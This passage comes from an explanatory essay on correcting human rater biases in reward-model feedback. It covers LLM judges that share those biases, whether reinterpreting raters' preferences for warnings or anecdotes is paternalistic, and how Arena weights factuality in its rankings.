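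A judge that prefers an answer with a cue may still recognise the cue when asked about it. But for some biases, the judge in Horter and colleagues' main experiment tended to misidentify which answer was biased. The researchers corrected this with 20 labelled examples of each bias. A similar set for transmission biases would be harder to build, because people would first have to agree on when to prefer an answer that contains a warning or an anecdote.

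If the judge favours warnings as the raters do, it may give a low D to choices that favour them. The β for those choices will then stay high, and the correction will do nothing. If the judge rates choosing an answer without a warning as careless, the correction could make the bias worse by weakening the labels that oppose it. Using several judges would not help if they all shared the bias. A developer should therefore test the judge on pairs with known cues before using it to change any human feedback.

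### Who decides that a preference is an error?

Horter and colleagues acknowledge that reinterpreting people's choices risks paternalism, but say they do so only where long-running psychological research has shown that people choose less rationally. This is a good defence for the Linda problem, where probability theory determines the right answer, but a weaker one for transmission biases, which need not be errors.

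The strength of the objection depends on the cue. If raters choose a confident answer that turns out to be false, a developer can appeal to the facts and probably to the raters' own wish for accurate information. If two answers are equally correct, raters who prefer the more direct wording are not obviously making a mistake. With warnings, evidence can establish how likely the danger is, but people differ in how much worry they will accept to avoid it. Raters who enjoy an explanation more because it involves other people are not making a factual error.

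Arena's corrections involve similar choices. Arena says that rewarding style is not wrong in itself, because a chatbot needs to communicate well. *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) describes Arena's fact-checking as more pedantic than most people would be. A detailed answer that is 90 per cent true may help a user more than a very short one that is entirely true. The 25 per cent weight is a compromise between the two measures. Visitors to the site can turn the factual correction off, but people who use a chatbot have no such control over corrections its developer made to the reward model.

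If a developer leaves biased feedback uncorrected, the most common taste among raters influences the answers that everyone gets. The developer could instead go back to a sample of raters, show them what the correction would change, and let them choose again. Raters who preferred a confident answer may well switch when they learn that it was false. But if raters who preferred an answer with a warning still want the warning after learning that the risk is one in a million, the developer can no longer say that the correction only restores what they really meant.
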